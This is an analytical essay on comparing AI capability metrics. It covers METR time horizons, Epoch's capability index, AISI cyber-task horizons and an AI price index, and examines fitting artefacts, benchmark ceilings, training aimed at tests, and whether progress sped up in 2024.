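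These release dates also put a straight line at a disadvantage in the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, eight months before the next model, and the other four came out within about seven months of one another. When the test leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it extends a line fitted to the other four back over a longer period than they cover. If the models scatter randomly around a true trend, the part of that prediction's squared error that comes from scatter is five times larger for the line than for the constant.

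Across all five dates, the line beats the constant on average only if the true yearly rise exceeds about 1.9 times the typical scatter of a model around the trend. With a scatter of 7 percentage points, the constant would still tend to beat the line if approval rates rose by 12 points a year, roughly the rate that METR's data suggest before normalisation.

An equivalence test doesn't support the view that both trends have the same slope either. The 90% interval for the slope gap in METR's main analysis runs from about 0.6 to 18.6 points a year, so the test would show equivalence only with a margin of nearly 19 points a year, about as large as the maintainers' entire normalised growth rate. Reviewing more patches from the same five models would narrow that interval, but the result would still depend just as much on which models METR chose. Reviewing patches from newer models would both narrow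 the interval and reduce that dependence. If those reviews extended the series from 15 months to 30, the standard error would fall by roughly half.

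## Finding out why two growth rates differ

A careful comparison can show that two growth rates differ without showing why, and the reason determines what to do next. If a fitting error has inflated one trend, that trend needs to be corrected. If models are improving faster at one kind of work than at another, both trends are right, and a forecaster needs the trend for the kind of work being forecast.

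Ruling out an artefact takes less work than proving that a difference is real, so it makes sense to check the models and dates behind each trend first, then the curve fitting, the range of each test and any training aimed at the test. If the growth rates still differ after these checks, the cause is probably the success criterion or the kind of task.

### Models and dates

A trend through all releases can slow even if no type of model has slowed. Suppose flagship and small models both gain 2 doublings a year, but small models are always 2 doublings lower. If small models make up none of the releases in the first year, a quarter in the second and half in the third, the average release gains only 1.5 doublings a year, while a frontier series still gains 2.

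Frontier series have a different weakness, because a record-setting score usually includes some luck. If the record is the higher score of two equally good models, and each measurement has an error of half a doubling, the record will be about 0.3 doublings too high on average. With ten such models it will be about 0.8 too high. If developers release models more often towards the end of the period, the frontier line gets steeper for this reason alone.

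An analyst can check for both problems by refitting the two trends on the models they share, over the same dates, and then leaving out one model at a time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did the leave-one-out check for its time horizons on cybersecurity tasks in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). It estimated that the horizon at 80% success had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Omitting any single model moved that figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no one model determines it. But AISI's estimate three months earlier was a doubling time of 8 months, a growth rate about 40% lower. AISI doesn't say what period the earlier figure covered, so a reader can't tell how much of the change came from newer models and how much from a different starting date.

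Growth rates sometimes differ between two periods because the pace of progress really changed. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* contrasts METR's long-run trend of 3.3-fold growth a year in time horizons with a much faster recent trend. It predicts that the slower pace will return once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. If that is right, both growth rates are correct for their periods, and it would be a mistake to compare one metric's recent growth with another's long-run growth.

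*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures how fast the price of using AI models is falling. A *matched-model* index follows each model's own price for as long as the model stays on sale. A *quality-adjusted* index estimates the price of a fixed level of capability, using a score that Zhu fits from 64 benchmarks, much as Epoch fits the ECI. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by about 7% a year and the quality-adjusted index by about 40% a year. Both figures can be right, because existing models barely got cheaper while better models kept arriving at the old prices, and a matched-model index doesn't count that improvement as a price drop.

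But the size of the gap depends on which months are compared. Zhu estimates the quality-adjusted index from 13 consecutive months at a time and chains the results. With 25-month stretches, the chained series can't start until January 2026. From then until July, the quality-adjusted price rose by about 6% a year while the matched-model price fell by about 1%, which reverses the comparison. The 95% interval for the quality-adjusted price runs from a steep fall to an even steeper rise, so six months of data are too few to tell whether it was rising or falling.

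Adding one month, August 2026, to the original series raises the quality-adjusted price decline from 40% to 52% a year. Zhu took the August prices from current web pages, whereas all the earlier prices came from archived pages. Only 9 of July's 295 price listings continued into August under the same label. Among the 203 models that Zhu could match across the two months, the median price didn't change. The apparent drop may therefore reflect the change in source more than cheaper models. Zhu's revised paper ends the main series in July, though Zhu made that decision after inspecting the August figures.

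The paper's first version also compared the price per token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) with the price per completed task. Newer models use many more tokens per task, so the two can diverge. With 7-month windows, the price per token fell steeply while the price per task seemed to rise. With 13-month windows, the price per task fell faster than the price per token. The November revision withdraws the result because the sign of the difference still varies with the window and every interval includes zero. Moving each end of the window can show whether there is a gap before anyone looks for its cause.

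### Curve fitting

A well-documented fitting error changed the slope of METR's time-horizon trend. The program that fits each model's success curve should choose the curve that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. Until 3 March 2026, it also penalised steep curves, so all the curves came out slightly too shallow. According to a sensitivity analysis METR published that month, the penalty tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones.

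The direction of the shift depends on where the data lie. A strong model succeeds on most of METR's tasks, so the data constrain its curve mainly at lengths below its horizon, and flattening the curve moves the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than the horizon, so flattening moves the crossing to shorter ones. Because weak models come first in a series and strong ones last, the trend line gets steeper while the order of the models stays the same.

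The error tilted the trend too little to explain why one metric grows twice as fast as another. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, and changed earlier models' horizons less. Spread over two years, that is about 0.16 doublings a year, or 4% of the growth rate METR reported for the period since 2024.

Other choices affect the 50% and 80% horizons in opposite directions. When METR tried several reasonable alternatives to its standard curve, recent 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. This happens because models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the standard curve has to be shallow to fit those failures. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. Its 80% horizon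 almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

Of the alternatives, a single steepness shared by all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. With a shared steepness, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon. The two horizons then grow at the same rate by construction, so their agreement would no longer be evidence of anything.

Errors in the task lengths can also change the slope of the trend line. METR estimates that 80% of researchers' guesses at a task's length fall within a factor of 4 of the true value. The tasks that appear longest therefore probably include many overestimates, which raises the horizons of models near the top of the range. METR tried to correct for this by adding extra noise to the lengths, measuring the effect, and extrapolating back to no noise. The correction lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by about a third but made little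 difference to models before Opus 4.5. It is very uncertain, since adding as much noise as was already there sometimes had no effect on the horizon and sometimes more than doubled it.

A few tasks can matter as much as the choice of curve. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Removing them changes most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, where Opus 4.5 had always failed.

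How much this affects a growth rate depends on the length of the series. On the full suite, Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings above Opus 4.5. If the horizon of Opus 4.5 is about the same without the public tasks, the gap shrinks to about 0.6 doublings, so a growth rate calculated from these two models would more than halve. But in a line fitted to ten evenly spaced models over two years, lowering the last model's horizon by the same amount reduces the slope by only 0.18 doublings a year, again about 4% of METR's recent pace.

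Zhu's price index is more sensitive. Its capability scale relies on ten benchmarks to link early models to recent ones, and six of them failed a test of whether they work the same way for models from different years. Dropping the six barely changes the ranking of 496 models (Spearman correlation 0.998), but it slows the quality-adjusted price decline from 40% a year to 29%. The index uses the distances between models as well as their order, and the six benchmarks account for much of the distance between generations. The interval for the 29% figure is wide and includes zero, so the size of the change is uncertain.

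Treating the fitted capability scores as exact, instead of allowing for their uncertainty, has an even larger effect, raising the decline to 59% a year. Fitting choices probably matter more here than on METR's chart because Zhu's scale, like the ECI, comes entirely from the models' own scores, while METR's is tied to how long people take to do the tasks.

If refitting moves the two ends of a series by different amounts, that is a sign of a fitting problem. This can be checked by fitting both metrics with several reasonable methods and plotting each model's change against its original value. A flat plot means the method has shifted the levels without changing the growth rate.

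### Floors, ceilings and caps

Near the top of a test's scale, scores level off even if ability keeps rising steadily, while the ranking of models stays the same. Near the floor, all models score close to zero, which hides early progress, so progress appears to speed up once scores begin to rise.

Time horizons usually become very imprecise at the ceiling rather than flattening. If a model passes nearly every long task, the fitted curve could cross 50% almost anywhere beyond the longest task. AISI's longest cyber task takes an expert an estimated 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. AISI can therefore say that both models beat its earlier trend, but not by how much.

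AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because, without that cap, the models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The cap is the same for every model, but it restricts some more than others. In AISI's longer simulated attacks, recent models benefit most from a larger token budget. Growth under a fixed cap is therefore probably slower than growth with as many tokens as each model can use. Estimating what a well-funded attacker could do would require the uncapped trend.

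Floors and ceilings are the likely cause if two trends agree for most of a period and separate only where one test's scores bunch up near 0 or 100%. Zhu dates a ceiling by counting a benchmark as saturated once at least half of the most capable tenth of models score within 5 points of 100%. By this rule, three of Zhu's ten linking benchmarks reached saturation, including the mathematics benchmark MATH Level 5 in May 2025. The count falls to one with a margin of 2 points and rises to six with a margin of 10. One can check for a ceiling effect by refitting both trends using only the range where both tests still separate models. If the gap closes, the ceiling caused it. Adding harder tasks is a better remedy, but someone has to write them and time people on them.

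### Training aimed at one metric

Developers can also raise one metric's growth rate by training models for the test it is based on. If they all do this to a similar degree, each new model gains more on that metric than on others, but the ranking of the models stays the same.

Training that covers just a few of METR's tasks could noticeably lengthen a model's measured horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, another LessWrong post, points out that frontier models' horizons in 2025 were between 1 and 4 hours, and that only 14 of METR's tasks were that long. The original suite had 170 tasks, and a horizon doubles with each extra 6 percentage points of raw score, or about 10 tasks. By this rough calculation, a developer whose training happened to cover five more tasks would lengthen its model's horizon by about 40%, even if the model had improved at nothing else.

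One sign that models have trained on a test's public tasks is that recent models beat their expected scores on that test, and by more on public tasks than on private ones. Opus 4.6 shows this pattern, but training on the tasks does not seem to be the cause. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The RE-Bench problems reward optimisation, and Opus 4.6 also did particularly well on Anthropic's own optimisation tasks. METR suspects that a few tasks had a large effect on the result.

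Leaked questions are harder to rule out for older benchmarks. One test compares models released before a benchmark with models released after it, because the earlier ones can't have trained on it. Zhu couldn't run this test on seven of the ten linking benchmarks because they are older than nearly every model in the data. The test that six benchmarks failed instead compares models by calendar year, after adjusting for capability and for curvature near the ceiling. Leaked questions would make a benchmark fail this test, but so would a real change in what developers train models to do.

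A better check is to write new tasks of the same kind and keep them private. If the recent models' advantage disappears on the new tasks, the public score overstated their progress. If it persists, the models have improved at that kind of task, even if they have improved less at other kinds.

### The standard of success

Two metrics can use the same tasks and models and still grow at different rates because they define success differently. In METR's review study, using maintainers instead of automated tests to judge success may have caused such a difference, though the evidence was weak. The largest measured effect comes from a LessWrong post, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, which replaces the fixed 50% success rate with the human success rate. By its calculation, the resulting horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

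The post has a good reason to compare models with people. METR recorded how often its human testers succeeded as well as how long they took, and their success rate, like the models', falls as tasks get longer, reaching 50% at 98 minutes. GPT-5's 50% horizon is already longer, at 137 minutes, so a requirement of 50% success at every task length is one that these people could not meet. The post therefore fits one curve to the human results and one to each model's, and uses the task length at which they cross as its metric. If the human curve is shallower than the model's, the model is more reliable on tasks shorter than the crossing and people on longer ones. For GPT-5, the curves cross at about 4.5 hours.

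In the notation of METR's curve, let $h_M$ and $\beta_M$ be the model's 50% horizon and steepness, and let $h_H$ and $\beta_H$ be the human ones. Setting the two success rates equal and solving for the task length $t^*$ gives

$$\log_2 t^* = \log_2 h_M + \frac{\beta_H}{\beta_M-\beta_H}\,\big(\log_2 h_M - \log_2 h_H\big).$$

The crossing is very sensitive to steepness because the fraction's denominator shrinks to zero as the model's curve becomes as shallow as the human one. The human steepness in METR's data is 0.38. A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 196 minutes would be exactly one doubling above the human horizon of 98 minutes.

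| Steepness of the model's curve | 50% horizon | Crossing with the human curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 3.3 hours | 6.5 hours |
| 0.57 | 3.3 hours | 13 hours |
| 0.475 | 3.3 hours | 52 hours |
| 0.40 | 3.3 hours | about 195 years |

The formula also explains most of the faster growth. If the steepness stays constant while the 50% horizon rises, the logarithm of the crossing rises $\beta_M/(\beta_M-\beta_H)$ times as fast as the logarithm of the horizon. For a steepness of 0.57, roughly that of GPT-5, the ratio is 3. If the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, the crossing then doubles every 2.3 months, with no extra progress by the models. Differences in steepness between models can account for the rest of the gap.

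The trend also depends on task lengths that nobody tested. Extrapolating back from GPT-5's 4.5 hours at one doubling every 1.9 months gives a crossing of about half a second for GPT-4 in March 2023, but METR's shortest tasks take a second. At the other end, Claude Opus 4.5 has a steepness of 0.40 and a crossing of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. According to the post, this figure shouldn't be taken literally, but it suggests that Opus 4.5 has roughly caught up with METR's human testers on tasks of every practical length.

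The weakest point is the human data. METR has played down its testers' success rates because the testers had little incentive to finish long tasks. Their fitted success rate on a 16-hour task is 22%. If better-motivated people would succeed 50% of the time, which is untested, the crossing for Opus 4.5 falls by a factor of about ten billion, from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes. The order of the two models then reverses, with Opus 4.5 ranking below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model whose crossing would be 39.4 minutes.

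A commenter on the post also objected that the ratio between a model's 50% and 80% horizons, which depends only on the model's steepness, showed no consistent trend before Opus 4.5. The post's author replied that OpenAI's models did show a statistically significant trend towards the human steepness, but conceded that models from all companies together did not until Opus 4.5 was included. METR's sensitivity analysis adds to the doubt. If one shared steepness predicts success on unseen task families better than a separate one for each model, the individual values are mostly noise, and the crossing magnifies that noise more than anything else.

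The post goes further and argues that the crossing follows a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Its statistical comparison strongly favours a hyperbola over an exponential for the crossing, but not for the 50% horizon. The comparison leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the post cautions that the result is sensitive to such choices. Under the hyperbola, models would overtake people at every task length in September 2026 against METR's measured baseline, and in December 2026 or April 2027 against stronger baselines. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) accepts that there is a good argument for faster-than-exponential growth eventually, but adds that there is little data on how strong the effect will be.

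The crossing measures something different from the 50% horizon, and it is arguably more useful for anyone who wants to know when AI will match people on long tasks. But the existing data can't support a growth rate of one doubling every 1.9 months. This or any other change of criterion can be tested by recomputing both horizons from the same runs under several plausible standards and discarding values outside the range of the tasks. If the growth rates still differ, the difference comes from the criterion.

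### The kind of work

Models may also improve faster at some kinds of work than at others. In July 2025 METR compared time horizons on nine benchmarks from different fields. Doubling times ranged from 2.5 to 17 months, with a median of about 4 months. METR describes the trends as similar exponentials with different absolute horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

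The trends are more similar in shape than in speed. A horizon that doubles every 2.5 months grows 28-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 17 months grows 1.6-fold. A forecaster can't assume that a particular domain's growth rate is close to the median, even though a typical domain's is.

A field's horizons can be short but growing quickly, and their growth rate determines how soon they reach a stronger field's present level. Horizons a hundred times shorter than that level would reach it in a little over two years if they doubled every 4 months, but would take more than nine years if they doubled only every 17 months.

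Cybersecurity seems to be one of the fields that keep pace with software engineering. AISI found a doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks and calculated 4.2 months for software tasks from METR's results, both at an 80% success rate. These equal 2.6 and 2.9 doublings a year. When AISI omitted one model at a time, its cyber estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which includes the software figure. This range isn't a confidence interval and the real uncertainty is wider, so the data give no reason to think the two fields progress at different speeds. The comparison is also inexact because the two organisations tested slightly different sets of models and AISI's token cap probably lowers its measured growth rate.

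The range of doubling times, from 2.5 to 17 months, is harder to explain away. Fitting choices changed METR's growth rates by a few per cent, whereas the slowest growth rate here would have to be wrong by a factor of four to match the median. Some of the spread may come from ceilings, short periods or poor estimates of human time, but probably not all of it. A second benchmark in each field, built by different people, would help to identify the cause. If both driving benchmarks show slow growth and both mathematics benchmarks show fast growth, the cause is likely to be the field, but if benchmarks within a field differ as much as benchmarks from different fields, it is likely to be the benchmarks themselves.

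### Errors and real differences

Correcting the measurements shrinks a gap caused by error, but a gap between two real quantities remains and reappears in new tests of the same quantities. The gap between Zhu's matched-model and quality-adjusted prices is probably real, though its exact size is in doubt, because better models are released at the prices of older ones. METR's fitting penalty was an error because it made success curves shallower than they are, and horizons based on those curves aren't a quantity anyone wanted to measure.

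Training an AI model for a test undermines claims about its general ability, but not claims about its scores on that test.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Error or real difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap closes when both trends use the same models | A different mix of models | Refit on the shared models, leaving out one at a time | Usually a mismatch in the comparison |
| The gap changes sign when the dates or window move | Too little data, or a new data source | Move each end of the period; look for listings or tasks that changed | No established difference |
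| Refitting moves weak and strong models by different amounts | The fitting method | Fit both metrics with several reasonable curves | Error |
| The gap appears only where scores approach 0 or 100% | A floor or ceiling | Refit on the range where both tests separate models; add harder tasks | Error |
| Recent models do unusually well on a test's public tasks | Training for the test, or a few influential tasks | Compare with new, private tasks of the same kind | Error for claims about general ability, if the advantage disappears |
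| The gap depends on the pass mark or the human baseline | The standard of success | Recompute from the same runs under several standards | Real, if the values lie within the tested range |
| The gap recurs on separate benchmarks from the same two fields | The kind of work | Add a second, independent benchmark in each field | Real |

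## Checking whether metrics agree that progress is speeding up

The growth rate of a single metric can also change over time, as later models improve faster than earlier ones. In 2024, both the ECI and METR's time horizon began to rise faster. This agreement could mean that AI progress itself sped up, but accelerations are hard to measure, and both of these may result from how researchers built the tests.

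### Why acceleration is a stricter test

Two metrics can have the same average growth rate over a period but differ on whether progress sped up. Suppose one metric scores the best model at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in five successive years, and another scores the same models at 0, 0.6, 1.4, 2.5 and 4. Straight-line fits have slopes of 1.00 and 0.99 a year, but the yearly gain is constant on the first metric and rises from 0.6 to 1.5 on the second. The same improvement may simply add more points near the top of the second metric's scale, so neither the identical rankings nor the matching growth rates can show whether progress sped up.

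Acceleration also takes far more data to measure. Suppose $N$ models are spread evenly over $T$ years and scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The standard error of the slope is about $\sqrt{12}\,\sigma/(T\sqrt{N})$. If we cut the series in the middle, each half has half the models and half the time, so the standard error of its slope is $2\sqrt{2}$ times as large. Subtracting one slope from the other adds another factor of $\sqrt{2}$:

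$$\text{SE}(b_2-b_1) = \sqrt{2}\cdot 2\sqrt{2}\cdot\text{SE}(b) = 4\,\text{SE}(b).$$

We would need 16 times as many models over the same period to measure the change in slope as precisely as the slope itself. If developers kept releasing models at the same rate, we would instead need a series about 2.5 times as long. Comparing the accelerations of two metrics is even harder, because both changes in slope are uncertain.

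This calculation assumes that we know when the change happened. Usually the analyst has to search for the date at which two lines fit best, and the best two lines will fit somewhat better than one even if the trend is steady with random scatter.

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to measure how often looking for a break in the frontier series leads to false alarms. They generated benchmark scores for models whose capability suddenly began to grow faster, fitted their index to the scores, and looked for a break. With moderate noise, they could detect a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months if it affected all models. But when they simulated steady progress, they still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. They therefore recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations that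 need other evidence. If we thought there was a 50% chance of a doubling before running the test, a positive result would raise that to only about 72%, even if the test never missed a real doubling.

### The speed-ups of 2024

Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to the ECI scores of the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the break and got the best fit at 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, an increase that Epoch puts at 90% in its headline. Epoch also applied the method to METR's horizons and found an increase of 40% from October 2024, which it calls consistent with the ECI result.

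The evidence for a break in the ECI is fairly good. In 2,000 resampled versions of the frontier series, a two-line fit scored better than a single line about 90% of the time by AIC and about 80% by BIC. Both criteria count the break date as one extra parameter, which is probably too small a penalty for a date chosen from thousands.

Epoch's 90% interval for the ECI's break runs from March 2023 to August 2024. This excludes October 2024, the estimated break date for the horizons, but that date is uncertain too. The size of the ECI's speed-up also hardly depends on which date we use. Refitting Epoch's 17 scores with the break fixed at 1 October 2024 gives slopes of 9.2 and 17.1 points a year, so the later slope is still about 1.9 times the earlier one. The fit is worse than with a break in April, but better than a single line.

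A simpler explanation for part of the difference in size is that the two series start at different times. The horizon series starts with GPT-2 in 2019, while the ECI series starts in December 2021. The table shows the results when both start with GPT-4 in March 2023, using the scores and TH1 horizons that Epoch published. The last two columns give the later slope divided by the earlier one.

| Start of the series | Break | ECI | Time horizon |
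|---|---|---|---|
| As published | April 2024 for the ECI, October 2024 for the horizon | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| March 2023 | October 2024 for both | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| March 2023 | April 2024 for both | 6.1 | 2.5 |

The ECI speeds up more than the horizon in every row, but both speedups vary so much that the published 1.9 and 1.4 are weak evidence of a real difference. The last row is especially unreliable because each series has only two models before the break. One of them is GPT-4, whose ECI score has a 90% interval from 115 to 133, a range equal to more than a year of progress at the later rate.

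Ho and colleagues found that their index grew 1.95 times as fast from April 2024, just below the threshold of 2 they had set. This doesn't independently confirm Epoch's result, because the ECI is a rescaled and updated version of their index. Ho and colleagues compare their speed-up with a shift in METR's doubling time from 7 months to 4, a factor of 1.75. So even for the time horizon alone, published estimates of the speed-up range from 40% to 75%.

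Both metrics rose faster after 2024 than before, so they agree on the direction of the change and roughly on its timing. But the data don't show that the two speed-ups were the same size. To test for that, an analyst could have required in advance that the interval for the ratio of the speed-ups lie between, say, 0.67 and 1.5. The data would almost certainly fail this test, because the 90% interval for the ECI's speed-up alone runs from 1.3 to 3.1.

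Progress can also speed up in ways other than a single break. Epoch AI notes that real accelerations might be more continuous and need other detection methods.

### Four metrics and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four metrics. Two are the ECI and METR's TH1.1 horizons. The third is an index of mathematical ability, fitted to answers on individual questions from benchmarks such as MATH Level 5 and FrontierMath. The fourth is a similar index fitted to WeirdML V2, a version of the benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks used in the comparison of levels.

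In the table, $y$ is a model's score and $t$ is the time in years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | $a + bt$ | Constant growth |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One line for reasoning models and one for the others |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break | BIC decides whether to include the break |
| Log-augmented linear | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Very gradual acceleration |
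| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Growth rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | Acceleration that depends on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Growth rate rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0-t)$ | Reaches infinity at a finite date |

For METR's metric, $y$ is the logarithm of the horizon, so the straight line represents exponential growth in minutes, and the exponential curve represents much faster growth.

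Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways to see whether the choice of models mattered. The first version kept only models that set a record on release, and the second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the record-setting scores into daily series. The third carried the best score forward until a new record, and the fourth drew a straight line between records, which prevents a burst of releases from looking like faster progress.

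A flexible curve can always follow past data closely, so Epoch scored the curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, measured its errors on later models, added one more observation, and repeated the process. The first cutoff was January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for the mathematics index and January 2025 for WeirdML V2. Epoch decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on their errors over the following six months. It also removed single observations or short stretches of data to see whether a different curve would then perform best.

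The ECI, the horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. The reasoning split, which fits a separate trend to reasoning models, predicted best on all three. Reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, started higher than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also did well on each metric, so Epoch says it can't determine a precise growth rate. The main conclusions were the same for all four ways of preparing the data. According to a later Epoch AI page, ECI scores have risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024 and by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

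The success of the reasoning split is less impressive as a forecast than it sounds, because analysts chose their list of curves after the event. Scoring on later data penalises a curve for following noise, but it doesn't correct for that hindsight. Nobody forecasting in early 2024 could have known that a second line was about to begin, or which models would belong to it. Epoch also says that the division isn't clean, because over the same few months developers used more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer.

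The three positive results are not independent either. They draw on many of the same models, and both the mathematics index and Ho and colleagues' fit include FrontierMath. Epoch AI also cautions that all three metrics concentrate on programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on these subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

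WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. One explanation in the study is that the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. If this is right, the acceleration is real but limited to the kinds of work that developers train for. The other explanation is that there is only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models, so the study could easily have missed a change in slope.

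### One speed-up or one shared artefact?

Lewis suspects that the 2024 speed-ups in the ECI and the time horizon come from a change in the tests. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, the skills these models are best at. If an index gives these skills more weight over time, it can accelerate even if every skill improves steadily.

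Suppose models gain 2 points a year in reasoning and 0.5 points a year in everything else. If the benchmarks test both equally, the index rises by 1.25 points a year. If new benchmarks then test only reasoning, it rises by 2 points a year. The index now rises 60% faster, although models are improving no faster in either area.

Lewis finds some support for this in the ECI's fitted slopes, which measure how sharply each benchmark separates models. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, and about twice as steep if the fit omits the penalty that Epoch uses to keep the estimates stable. He would expect steeper slopes on newer benchmarks if the index had moved towards the strengths of the newest models.

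A steeper slope doesn't by itself inflate measured progress, though. If a benchmark's slope is 1, a rise in score from 50% to 88% implies a gain of 2 units of capability, but if the slope is 1.5, the same rise implies a gain of only 1.3. If the fit has estimated the slopes correctly, it already accounts for this. The argument also has to assume that newer benchmarks measure a different mix of skills, which can't be established from the slopes.

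Roughly the easiest quarter of the tasks behind METR's metric are SWAA tasks, single software actions that take people seconds. Most of the rest are HCAST tasks, which are longer and involve many steps. Lewis observes that the share of tasks completed by the best models starts to rise faster after about 25%, close to where the SWAA tasks run out.

Multi-step tasks should separate models more sharply than single-step tasks, because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task about 35% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it about 60% of the time. A gap of 5 percentage points per step becomes a gap of 25 on the whole task, so steady improvement in accuracy per step would produce faster gains once a model moves on to the longer tasks. Lewis points out that METR's original paper found a steeper trend when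 it used only the HCAST tasks. The change from single-step to multi-step tasks could also explain why replacing Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks with successes lowered its 50% horizon.

The timing is a problem for this part of the argument. In METR's results from the older suite, republished by Epoch AI, a version of GPT-3.5 averages 21% and the original GPT-4 averages 36%. The best models had therefore passed 25% by March 2023, more than a year before the horizons sped up. In the earlier table, the horizons also accelerate in the series that start with GPT-4, even though all the models in those series are past the join. The join could still have had an effect, because GPT-4's horizon was only about five minutes and still depended heavily on the short tasks. But if the join caused the speed-up, it must have done so gradually.

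*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* acknowledges that its evidence is weak. A footnote accepts that the slopes would look the same if newer benchmarks really did separate models better and the fit had correctly allowed for this. The older, easier benchmarks may also get shallow slopes because most of the tested models are recent and score near the ceiling on them. The choice of 2024 as the dividing line was arbitrary, and Lewis had to look up some benchmarks' release dates himself.

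Several analyses could help to separate a real speed-up from an artefact.

| Analysis | If models really sped up | If the tests caused the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Refit the ECI using only benchmarks released before 2024 | The bend remains | The bend shrinks or disappears |
| Refit the ECI with the same balance of reasoning and other skills in every period | The bend remains | The bend shrinks or disappears |
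| Recompute the horizons from HCAST tasks alone | Models released since GPT-4 still accelerate | They improve at a steady rate |
| Follow one fixed set of tasks that can separate models from 2023 to 2026 | Progress bends upwards in 2024 | Progress stays on a straight line |

Lewis did not refit the index on earlier or later benchmarks, because he thought sparser data would probably hide a real change in trend. If the change still appeared on the older benchmarks, that would be strong evidence that it was not an artefact, but its absence would show little. Many of the older benchmarks are also close to their ceilings, which would flatten the scores of recent models.

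WeirdML V2 comes closest to the fixed set of tasks in the last row, and its trend is a straight line, as the artefact explanation predicts. Epoch's explanation, that developers have not trained models for such a restricted setting, predicts the same result.

Comparing models released at about the same time gives some evidence that doesn't depend on how the tests changed. In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-4o from November 2024 scores 129.8 on the ECI, and o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released a month later, scores 142.3. The 12.5-point gap equals about ten months of progress at the rate Epoch found after the break. A gradual change in the benchmarks can't produce such a gap between models released a month apart, although the benchmarks' general emphasis on reasoning could exaggerate it. Reasoning models therefore probably brought a real jump, at least in the skills that these benchmarks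 test, but a lasting change in the growth rate is harder to establish.

Neither Epoch nor METR seems to have published a direct reply to Lewis. Epoch had already conceded part of his point in its study, published about four months before his essay, by being cautious about mathematics and programming. If reasoning really sped up while other skills did not, a reasoning-heavy index would accurately reflect the change in reasoning but would be misleading as a measure of AI capability in general.

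### Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's index

A later dispute concerned a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. In the model's system card, Anthropic introduced the AECI, its own version of the ECI. Anthropic fitted it to results for about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models and benchmarks link the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

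Anthropic uses the slope of this index to monitor whether its progress is speeding up. It fits one line to the Anthropic models that set a new company record before a chosen break and another to those after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. It did this with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

The breaks are so close to the end of the series that the later slope depends on very few models. Mythos Preview came out about two months after its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. If the break is at Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview's score is 3 points too high, the error adds 18 points a year to the later slope, more than the growth rate that Epoch measured for the ECI. The system card says the error bars for Mythos Preview are large because most of the benchmarks are too easy for it. It calls the choice of benchmarks the greatest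 uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to the model's strengths. Anthropic also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available at the time, to check whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out.

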